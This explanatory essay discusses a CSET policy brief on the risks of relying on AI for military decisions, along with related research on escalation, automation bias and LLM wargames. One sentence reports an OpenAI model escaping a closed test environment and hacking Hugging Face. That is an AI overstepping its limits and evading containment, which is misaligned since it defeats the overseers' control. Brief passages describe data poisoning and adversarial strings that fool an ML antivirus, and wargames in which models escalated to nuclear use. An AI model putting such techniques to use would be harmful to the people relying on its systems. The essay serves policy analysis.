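# The CSET Report on the Risks of Using AI for Military Decision Advantage

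## What the report argues and why militaries want AI for decisions

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* is a policy brief about the dangers of relying on artificial intelligence (AI) for military decisions in a crisis. Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim published it in March 2023 with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They advise the militaries that build and use such systems, and they want the US government to set a standard and encourage China to take similar precautions.

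Hoffman and Kim argue that leaders adopt AI to reduce uncertainty in war, but that AI systems sometimes fail in unexpected ways and so add uncertainty of their own. They are mainly concerned with how such failures interact with the pressures of a crisis and the habits of the people in charge. They argue that this combination can cause escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether by accident, through bad information or by a leader's deliberate choice.

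Hoffman was a research fellow on CSET's CyberAI Project and had earlier worked on cyber strategy and the overlap between cybersecurity and nuclear weapons, according to his CSET profile page, *Wyatt Hoffman*. His cybersecurity background probably explains why the brief treats an AI system as something that an enemy will attack and that may also break by itself.

### Decision advantage and the software meant to provide it

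Decision advantage is the ability to understand a situation and decide better and faster than an opponent. For example, a naval commander might learn within an hour that enemy submarines have left port, work out where they are going, and move her ships before the enemy expects a response. She would have decision advantage even if her ships were no better than the enemy's.

A decision support system is software that gathers or analyses information, or suggests options, but unlike a missile's guidance system, it leaves the decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed products on offer, from narrow tools to broad ones. One narrow tool uses an image of terrain to work out what a sniper at a given point could see. Palantir's AIP, a broad one, merges separate streams of data to show a commander the state of the battlefield and help identify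 targets. Vendors and officials have also proposed systems that forecast political instability or give early warning that another country is preparing for war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, write that the US military already uses such software and that it shapes lethal decisions.

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) is subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage". The outcomes it lists include better battlefield awareness and faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, made a project named Agent Network one of seven priorities in its January strategy. The project develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

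China's military has shown interest in using AI for decisions. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (notices inviting companies to bid for a contract) that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests with keywords and a language model, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Some requests were for software to predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. At least one was for help planning a military response to "major international and domestic events". Another described a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

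The Chinese military, like the US military, wants AI partly for speed and precision. It also has a reason of its own: it doubts its officers' judgment and hopes software will compensate. That is a reason to worry about relying on human review as a safeguard, since an officer whose superiors distrust his judgment is in a poor position to overrule the software they bought to improve it.

The study gives good evidence of what the Chinese military wants, but only weak evidence of the systems it already has. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any request led to a working system. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and the study does not cover classified purchases. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite individual ones, so outsiders cannot easily check how it interprets them. Even so,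 Probasco and colleagues think the direction is clear enough to warn that relying too much on these systems could raise the risk of miscalculation. They add that if Chinese leaders come to use Chinese software to interpret world events, the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals in a crisis.

### Why a system that works can suddenly fail

Most of this software uses machine learning, which means it looks for patterns in a large set of examples and uses them to predict, instead of following rules that people wrote. As a result, according to CSET's executive summary of the brief, there is always some chance that it will behave unexpectedly or fail.

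An earlier, separate brief, Hoffman's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), illustrates the mechanism with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The rule worked on a set of photographs in which the wolves tended to stand in snow and the huskies did not, but it fails on a photograph of a husky in snow. The system was built to pick up any correlation that helped it predict, even one unrelated to the animals themselves, so the failure can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Developers often cannot see which correlations a system has picked up, and there are far too many possible inputs to test one by one.

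AI models can also fail when the world stops resembling their training data. Models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Probasco and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on decision support, note that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston might do badly over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. War makes this problem worse because relevant data is scarce. Militaries would like to forecast uprisings, for example, but these number in the hundreds at most, compared with orders of magnitude more weather events, and adversaries work hard to hide their rarest and most valuable weapons. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also produce confident-sounding falsehoods and then made-up justifications for them.

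Adversaries can also sabotage AI systems. Researchers took apart a machine-learning antivirus program and found that it strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they attached one of these strings to a malicious file, the program let the file through. An attacker with earlier access can corrupt the training data, so that the system has a weakness before it enters service.

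Hoffman and Kim argue that existing techniques for making AI more robust tend to reduce performance somewhere else, so solving one problem may worsen another. This takes up one sentence of the summary, but Hoffman had explained the reasoning in 2021. A developer can choose training pictures that teach the classifier to ignore snow, but snow was a useful clue, and without it the system is worse at telling wolves from huskies. He also compares two hypothetical self-driving cars. One crashes once in a million miles, while the other crashes once in a hundred thousand but is harder for an attacker to fool. The first is the better choice if an attack is unlikely.

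That solution is not available when the system has to predict the enemy's behaviour. Hoffman's example is software that looks for malicious programs communicating with their controllers. Training it on disguised traffic makes it harder to fool with disguises, but might make it worse at noticing undisguised traffic. A military warning system could face the same problem. In an invented example, if its designers teach it to disregard radio chatter because an enemy can fake it, the system may miss a real attack that the chatter would have revealed.

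Hoffman says that researchers have observed the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in a range of settings and that the two "may be" in fundamental conflict, which is a weaker claim than saying they always are. His evidence comes largely from image recognition and cybersecurity, so applying it to battlefield software is an inference, though a reasonable one. He also reports that in 2020 a group of researchers defeated 13 defences that others had presented at leading conferences, even though each had already been tested against repeated attacks. This casts doubt on whether such systems can be repaired, and a military may give up accuracy to make a system more robust without knowing how much more robust it has become.

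### The dilemma, with numbers

Hoffman and Kim write that decision makers hope AI will clarify what is happening on the battlefield, what their adversaries intend and are capable of, and whether their own forces could withstand an attack. But relying on AI creates a new uncertainty about how likely the system is to fail and what would follow if it did. Hoffman and Kim call this the core dilemma.

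The following example is not from the report. Suppose the chance that an enemy is attacking on any given occasion is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that an attack is under way?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

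or about 8.7%. Most people guess far higher. The reason it is so low is that attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real ones. In 100,000 occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 95 of them, but it would also raise 999 false alarms.

A leader who knows these figures faces ordinary uncertainty, which she can tolerate. Now suppose she doesn't know the false-alarm rate. Engineers measured 1% in peacetime, but in a crisis forces move, communications change, and the enemy may be feeding the system deceptive data, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

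| False-alarm rate | Real alarms per 100,000 occasions | False alarms per 100,000 occasions | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | about 8.7% |
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | about 1.9% |

The same alarm could mean that the chance of an attack is about even or close to zero. She bought the system to find out whether an attack was coming, but she can't interpret its alarm without knowing something about the system itself.

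She could average over the possible false-alarm rates, but she would have to guess how much weight to give each one. Equal weights for the three rates in the table give an average of about 2% and a chance of attack of about 4.5%, and it is hard to see where better weights would come from. Probasco and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds, so a doubtful alarm is most convincing to people who already expect an attack. If leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10 because relations have collapsed, the alarm raises it to about 91% at the 1% false-alarm rate, and to between 68% and 99% across the whole range of rates.

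Many people trust a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In one of their cases, which did not involve AI, a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. A commander facing a possible attack may have only minutes to reconsider, far less than the years those officials had.

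AI cannot remove all uncertainty about what an enemy will do, though some military writing suggests that it could. Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" and respond with the example of a coin. You can learn that a coin is fair by tossing it enough times, but you still can't predict the next toss. An enemy's actions tomorrow are at least partly unpredictable in the same way, even with a better model.

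Hoffman and Kim write of "harnessing AI effectively" and do not oppose its military use. They think that careful design of AI systems and the decision procedures around them can make failures rarer and limit the damage. They would use AI for narrow questions it handles well, leave humans to judge an adversary's intent, and consider ruling AI out of some areas altogether. Their warning is not mainly about speed. In CSET's summary, strategists in the United States and China hope AI will bring faster decisions, among other benefits, and the race to decide first adds to the pressure in a crisis. But slowing everything down would not remove the danger Hoffman and Kim describe, because a system that has learned the wrong pattern, or that an enemy has corrupted, would still give bad advice.

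## How an AI failure could lead to escalation

Hoffman and Kim describe three ways an AI failure could make a crisis worse, and sort them by what the people involved intended. Accidental escalation comes from an event or effect that nobody intended, such as a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, leaders act on purpose but don't foresee that the act will escalate the crisis, perhaps because their information is wrong. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to escalate, for instance because they fear losing a capability if they wait. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) had already distinguished accidental from inadvertent escalation, separating a state that escalates unintentionally from one that acts intentionally without knowing that it is crossing an opponent's red line.

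The following scenarios are hypothetical and do not come from the brief. In each, two nuclear-armed countries, Northland and Southland, are in a standoff over an island that both claim.

### Accidental escalation: effects that spread

According to CSET's summary, accidental escalation begins with an offensive operation that uses AI or interferes with an opponent's AI. The operation causes failures that its planners did not foresee, and these cause further failures.

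Suppose Northland wants to disable the software that Southland uses to track ships near the island. It releases a malicious program that uses AI to find its own way through Southland's networks. Northland's planners don't know that the ship tracker shares computers with Southland's missile warning system. The program spreads, and the missile warning screens go blank. Southland's leaders fear that a nuclear attack is starting, since an attacker would want to blind them first. They put their forces on alert and send mobile missile launchers out of their bases. Northland's leaders believe they have disabled only a ship tracker, so they see no innocent reason for the launchers to move and conclude that Southland is preparing to strike.

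The shared computers are realistic. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, notes that states use some of the same warning and command systems for both conventional and nuclear missions. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a civilian precedent for an AI program exceeding its intended limits, in which an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which detected it almost instantly.

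Analysts have proposed interfering with an opponent's military AI. An article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that US and allied forces could exploit China's dependence on AI for decisions, and lists jamming and attacks on machine-learning systems among the ways to disrupt that AI. According to the article, such attacks would leave Chinese commanders without reliable AI-generated intelligence. But they might instead leave commanders with false intelligence that they still trust, and an attacker who has never been able to test the system would struggle to predict which outcome to expect.

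A defensive system could also lead to escalation. In one scenario from *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), China's early-warning radar detects missile interceptors as they reach the stratosphere. Chinese commanders believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike.

Northland could have prevented the escalation by postponing the operation until it knew what else the ship tracker was connected to, and Southland could have kept its missile warning on separate machines. Once the screens are blank, Northland can still explain what happened, but it would have to admit to an attack and Southland would have to believe the explanation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trust erodes badly after an AI weapon causes an unintended disaster, because the state responsible cannot explain the failure convincingly or guarantee that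 there won't be another. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident.

### Inadvertent escalation: bad information

Escalation can start with an AI system that is insecure, poorly trained or applied to the wrong kind of problem. Suppose Southland has software that estimates whether Northland is about to attack. Its developers had no real attacks to train it on, so they used simulated ones, and in every simulation Northland's hospital ships sailed for the coast first. When an earthquake hits Northland's coast and the hospital ships sail to help, the software estimates a 90% chance of an attack. Southland's leaders order their navy to mine the waters around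 an island to defend against an invasion they believe is under way. Northland's leaders, who had not planned an invasion, think Southland is exploiting the disaster to seize the island, and they send warships to clear the mines.

This software ran without malfunctioning, but it had learned the wrong pattern, like the classifier that used snow to recognise wolves. Horowitz expects the same difficulty with nuclear early warning, where developers would also have to train the software on simulated attacks.

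Southland could have avoided the error by asking the software a narrower question, such as whether the hospital ships had left port, and having analysts work out why. A percentage from the software offers little protection, because the software calculates it from the same faulty pattern. Southland's leaders needed evidence from another source, and a news report of the earthquake would have been enough.

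A sceptical person can also stop an error from leading to escalation. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) cites CNN's reporting that in spring 2026 a closer review stopped US forces from boarding a Chinese ship whose cargo a chatbot had misidentified.

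Militaries can't count on having an officer like Petrov to recognize a false alarm. Horowitz worries that a military that completely trusted AI early warning might use fewer watch officers or none, and that automation bias might lead any who remained to accept a false alarm. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Better software may therefore not reduce mistakes proportionally, because people may stop looking for the errors that remain.

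Distrust makes escalation less likely. Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered a Taiwan crisis in which a fake video shows Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. It concluded that uncertainty about what was real would probably slow American policymakers down, though public outcry over the video could push them towards a tougher response. Inadvertent escalation is therefore most likely when leaders trust the software, and a leader who has recently seen it make an error may be fairly safe from this danger.

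### Deliberate escalation: fear of waiting

An AI system can contribute to deliberate escalation even if it never gives a wrong answer. This can happen when leaders discover that someone has compromised the system, doubt that a critical capability will work or survive, and believe that war is close.

Suppose Southland protects its missile launchers by moving them along routes that software chooses. Its engineers find that an intruder has had access to the software for months. They can't tell whether the intruder copied the routes, altered them or just looked around. Southland's leaders already expect war within days, and they now fear that Northland could destroy the launchers in its first attack. They bomb Northland's airbases while they still have the launchers. Northland had broken in only to gather intelligence, so its leaders consider the bombing unprovoked and retaliate.

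Hoffman described the misreading at the centre of this scenario in an earlier CSET paper, *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*. He argued that machine learning gives states another reason to break into each other's networks ahead of time, since attacking or defending machine-learning systems may require inside knowledge. If an intrusion could expose weaknesses in the target's machine-learning defences, the target may see it as an even greater threat, whatever the intruder's motive.

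A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the discovery matters even if Southland's view of Northland's intentions stays the same. Let F be the cost to Southland of a war in which it strikes first, S the cost of a war in which Northland strikes first, and p the chance that Northland will attack if Southland waits. Striking first costs F for certain, while waiting costs p × S on average. A leader who cares only about the average cost will strike first when

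p > F / S

If Southland's launchers are safe, being struck first is only somewhat worse than striking first. With F = 80 and S = 100, Southland should strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely. If Northland can destroy the launchers, S might rise to 200, which lowers the threshold to 40%. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 50% would then strike rather than wait. Merely suspecting that the launchers are exposed has much of the same effect. If Southland thinks there is an even chance that they are, S averages 150 and the threshold is about 53%.

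The calculation helps identify where to intervene, although real leaders don't decide by formula. Southland could keep S low by putting missiles on submarines or by having a backup that doesn't depend on the software, such as officers who choose the routes themselves. A quick and credible investigation might show that the launchers are safe. Northland could stay out of systems that protect nuclear forces, since the intelligence it gains there may not be worth the fear it causes.

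### How Johnson's account differs

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, published his account of AI and inadvertent escalation about a year and a half before the brief. He is mainly concerned with how a conventional conflict between nuclear powers could turn nuclear. He uses three causes that the scholar Barry Posen had identified in 1991:

- The security dilemma is the problem that measures a state takes for its own safety can make others feel less safe. A state may improve its surveillance for defence, while its rival fears that the same sensors will guide an attack.
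- The "fog of war" is the confusion of a conflict. Johnson argues that digital technology adds to it by giving leaders more unverified information and less time, and by helping outsiders spread disinformation.
- Offensive military doctrine favours early attacks on an enemy's forces and command systems. The enemy may take a conventional attack of this sort for the first step in destroying its nuclear weapons.

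None of these routes to escalation requires an AI system to fail, which is the main difference from Hoffman and Kim's account. Software that tracks missile launchers frightens an opponent because it is accurate, and making it more reliable could increase that fear. The fear may also be exaggerated, since Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they cite outdated or inaccurate projections. A military could therefore follow all of Hoffman and Kim's advice on preventing failures and still frighten an opponent into escalating.

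Johnson also draws the boundaries between types of escalation differently. He treats "use it or lose it" pressure, the pressure to use nuclear weapons before an enemy can destroy them, as a source of inadvertent escalation, because the state that creates the pressure may not have meant to. Hoffman and Kim would call the resulting strike deliberate, because the leaders who order it know what they are doing. Both labels fit Southland's attack on the airbases, because Southland chose to attack and Northland provoked it without meaning to. Johnson accepts that the categories overlap. In one of his examples, a third party's false-flag attack on a state's nuclear command system leads that state to believe a rival is about to strike.

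The two accounts agree closely on dependence. Johnson describes a "capability/vulnerability paradox" in which a military's reliance on a resource its enemy can exploit gives both sides a reason to strike first. He thinks AI could also lower the risk, for example by reducing false alarms, helping China tell conventional weapons from nuclear ones in an incoming attack, or finding flaws in command systems before an enemy does. His argument is theoretical, and he says the effect of the new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis is untested.

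### The objection that wars are not accidents

Leaders may be much better at de-escalating than these scenarios imply. In *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few have begun without policymakers' authorisation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and US leaders held off on retaliating. Neither the Iranian-backed drone strike that killed three American soldiers in January 2024 nor Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel that April started a full-scale war.

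Others have made similar arguments. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) write that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but not a cause. The Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen* argues that fighting is so ruinous that states have strong reasons to avoid war and to contain the wars they do fight. Even Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, who worry about automation in nuclear forces, know of no accidental war.

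The objection is strongest against the accidental route. The Iranian examples are weak evidence for this because both attacks were intentional. They show that leaders can tolerate an attack without escalating, which is different from recognising an accident. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) describes a closer parallel, in which an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022. India called it an accident, nobody was hurt, and Pakistan did not respond as feared. If leaders can accept that explanation for a missile, they can probably accept it for some software failures, at least where the damage is small.

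Inadvertent escalation is harder to dismiss in this way. American leaders in 1962 knew they had lost a plane and could argue about what it meant. Southland's leaders, with their 90% estimate, don't know there is a mistake to step back from. They might learn of it when Northland protests, but only if they believe Northland over their own software. Lin-Greenberg himself says that avoiding war requires both sides to show restraint without losing face, and to communicate directly or indirectly. Bad information makes restraint look foolish and the other side's messages look deceptive.

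Deliberate escalation is barely affected, because in that case policymakers do authorise the war. The destruction war would bring deters them less than it might seem. In the calculation above, doubling both F and S does not change the threshold, so leaders who think war is coming anyway have no added reason to wait if it would be more terrible.

Hoffman and Kim also warn of escalation, which covers much more than the outbreak of war. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green find no accidental war, but they do find historical examples of unintended escalation before and during conflicts. Not everyone accepts that chance matters so little. Wuthnow's *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) distinguishes a "war of chance" from a war that China chooses and one it feels forced into. According to StratNews Global's summary, he argues that a conflict beginning with a miscalculation is the most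 likely danger over Taiwan and the hardest to eliminate. Hal Brands thinks countries tend to avoid wars that neither side wants, but he grants that leaders misjudge and that rising tension can make de-escalation harder. Lin-Greenberg's objection gives good reason to doubt that one malfunction would start a war, but much less reason to doubt that false information or a compromised system could.

### Confidence in retaliation

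Leaders are more likely to strike first out of fear if they think their weapons are vulnerable. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to adopt AI in dangerous ways, such as letting software launch weapons automatically. AI offers speed and endurance with some loss of reliability. A state that can retaliate whatever happens has little use for the extra speed, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first minutes may accept the lower reliability.

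Horowitz suggests that this may be one reason why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the head of Air Force Global Strike Command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which may feel more vulnerable, might find automation more tempting. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, an underwater drone meant to carry a nuclear weapon, but its case fits the theory less well. Horowitz attributes its interest to weak conventional forces rather than to doubt about its ability to retaliate. He also thinks autocrats may take more risks because they distrust their own soldiers. He calls the link between confidence and adoption an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far.

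AI might undermine that confidence by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find. Horowitz is doubtful, since a launcher can move after a sensor spots it and before a weapon arrives, and tracking submarines would take an enormous number of sensors. Discovering an intrusion could undermine confidence much faster. Southland might have been one of Horowitz's secure states until its engineers found the intruder. It had only let software plan its trucks' routes, which is less reckless than adopting an automatic launch system.

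If Horowitz is right, the worst risks may lie outside the US-China rivalry that Hoffman and Kim emphasise. A state that doubts it could retaliate has more reason both to hand nuclear tasks to unreliable software and to strike first when that software appears compromised.

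## How researchers have used, tested and disputed the argument

Researchers who cite Hoffman and Kim's brief mostly use it as background rather than test its argument. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) cite it twice, first to support a remark that people increasingly discuss using AI agents for high-stakes decisions. Later they describe it as a study of the opportunities and risks of military AI, focused on how the United States and China see its potential. They don't say whether they agree with the brief, and their summary omits its three routes to escalation.

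Hickey (2024), of OpenAI, also cites the brief in *The GPT Dilemma* but focuses on a different kind of uncertainty. He argues that a state will struggle to tell whether a rival is using foundation models, large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks, for civilian or military purposes. The rival could adapt a company's customer-service model to analyse intelligence, or run military simulations on computers meant for climate research. A government might therefore mistake a harmless project for a military build-up even if every system involved works properly. This puts Hickey closer to Johnson than to Hoffman and Kim. He also sees a possible benefit, because states could use the same models to sift large amounts of information for signs of military use.

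### Language models that played countries

Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in a crisis without human oversight. They invented eight countries loosely based on real ones. In each simulation, a single language model played all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day it wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating trade agreements to launching a nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences, and the next day began from there. The researchers ran the simulations with five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base), starting from a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

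All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict, and tended to start arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasoning they generated for violent actions cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first. GPT-4-Base escalated the most, but it was the only model without further training on human feedback, and Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of models in use.

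These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. Rivera and colleagues also warned at the time that their instructions probably affected the models' behaviour, so readers should not generalise from the results to how other AI decision makers would act.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models with a simpler method. The researchers had experts write 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers then swapped different countries into the scenarios to produce more than 66,000 questions, and asked seven models to choose among fixed responses. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less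 escalatory action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

Jensen and colleagues don't claim to know the right answer to any scenario, so they can't say which model gave the best advice. But two headquarters facing the same crisis could get more or less aggressive advice because their software came from different suppliers, and the officers reading it might not know that. Jensen and colleagues also describe earlier research as mixed, with at least one wargame study finding that AI does not necessarily lead to escalation.

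### Whether better instructions are enough

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think this research has caused too much alarm. They cite Hoffman and Kim among critics who argue that removing humans "from the loop" could endanger civilians or make escalation worse. That description only partly fits Hoffman and Kim, who mostly discuss software that leaves a person in charge.

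Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, using only the neutral starting point. They tested two simple ways to reduce escalation. One was to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to the instructions, for example by telling the model to write about de-escalation before choosing its actions. They ran each version ten times and scored the actions from −2 for a peaceful step such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

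| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of only 8%. The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per run, or about six in total across eight countries and ten runs. There were none when the model was instructed to consider de-escalation.

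Lowering the temperature and adding the de-escalation instruction slowed the escalation, but some remained in every version. By the last day, the score had risen to 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction, both slightly above the original version's average over the whole game.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are "premature". They argue that Mistral-7B was a hard test, because its developers had done less than others to train it to avoid harmful answers, and that more sophisticated models should be easier to control. They also think governments will adopt the technology anyway, so advice on using it well is more useful than warnings.

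Their results show that Rivera and colleagues' findings depend heavily on the set-up, which weakens any case for restrictions that rests on those findings alone. (Rivera and colleagues had asked for caution and more research, not a ban.) But a test of one small model in one scenario is weak support for a conclusion about all national security software. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that surrendered whenever it could would have scored very well. If a few dozen words can make a model much less aggressive, different words could presumably make it more aggressive. An officer who wants forceful options might write them without realising how much they changed the advice.

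All of these wargames also differ from the brief in the role they give AI. Their models acted as states and chose what to do, whereas Hoffman and Kim are worried about systems that give people wrong information. An instruction to consider de-escalation would not have corrected Southland's false estimate in the hospital-ship scenario, and a lower temperature might only have made the software repeat the mistake more consistently.

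The experiments are still relevant if people simply do what the software suggests. Rivera and colleagues distinguished between AI that advises a person and AI that has authority to act. They considered advice the more likely and safer use, but worried that people might come to follow it with so little thought that the software was effectively in charge. Whether that would happen depends on the people, so a wargame played entirely by models can't test it.

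### How future officers treat advice from an algorithm

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn (who works at CSET), Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. Each participant identified a target in a hypothetical military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. This let the researchers see who relied too much on the algorithm and who rejected it too readily.

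Kahn and colleagues thought the cadets might be either more or less prone to automation bias than the public. Officers might trust software too much because combat leaves them little time, because they know their own limits, or because they don't understand the technology well. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they have a strong reason to learn when it fails, since they may use it in combat. The cadets proved less prone to these errors than the public, and their trust better matched the algorithm's reliability.

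This is encouraging and counts somewhat against the assumption that military personnel will defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that training works, because Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference, and West Point's selection of students might explain part of it. The cadets were also volunteers. The course director emailed 529 of them, offered a tiny course bonus, and received 236 completed surveys. They answered in May 2025, while the data on the public came from research published in 2024, so people's familiarity with AI may have changed in between.

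The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. In a real crisis, many decision-makers will be politicians or older officers who never took West Point's current courses, so a military would need to test them separately, preferably under pressure.

The study's evidence suggests that training should not simply teach distrust, because rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as accepting wrong advice. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes, an American warship, correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently highly accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for military software, officers should probably practise with systems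 that are sometimes wrong, so that they learn to notice the errors.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

The real case of the misidentified Chinese cargo came to light in September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It falsely claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military had begun preparing to intercept it.

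CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to passages that Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduced, all four knew of plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives more of CNN's account of the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials looked closely at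 the report only shortly before the planned operation, when they learned how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

Much about the incident remains unknown. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) points out that CNN's story does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials found the mistake. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts, misread a genuine document or repeated an error already in the intelligence, and each would call for a different remedy.

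Nobody has publicly confirmed the story either. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, and the many later articles repeat CNN's reporting, so they add no independent evidence. Senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate this and other reported failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish that the failures happened.

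If CNN's account is right, the incident closely follows the first steps of inadvertent escalation. An AI system produced bad information, and people with the power to act believed it and began to prepare a deliberate operation they would not otherwise have planned. The later steps never happened, because no American boarded the ship and China had nothing to respond to. There is no sign that an enemy had tampered with the chatbot. Of the failures Hoffman and Kim describe, the most likely here is that the analyst gave the chatbot a problem it could not solve reliably, but that is a guess without knowing what the analyst asked.

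The label "inadvertent" does not fully fit, since any American officer would expect boarding a Chinese ship to anger China. But the officers could not foresee how the boarding would look once they searched the cargo. They would have expected to find nuclear parts, which might have made it hard for China to retaliate or even complain. Without those parts, China would have seen an unprovoked seizure in the middle of a war.

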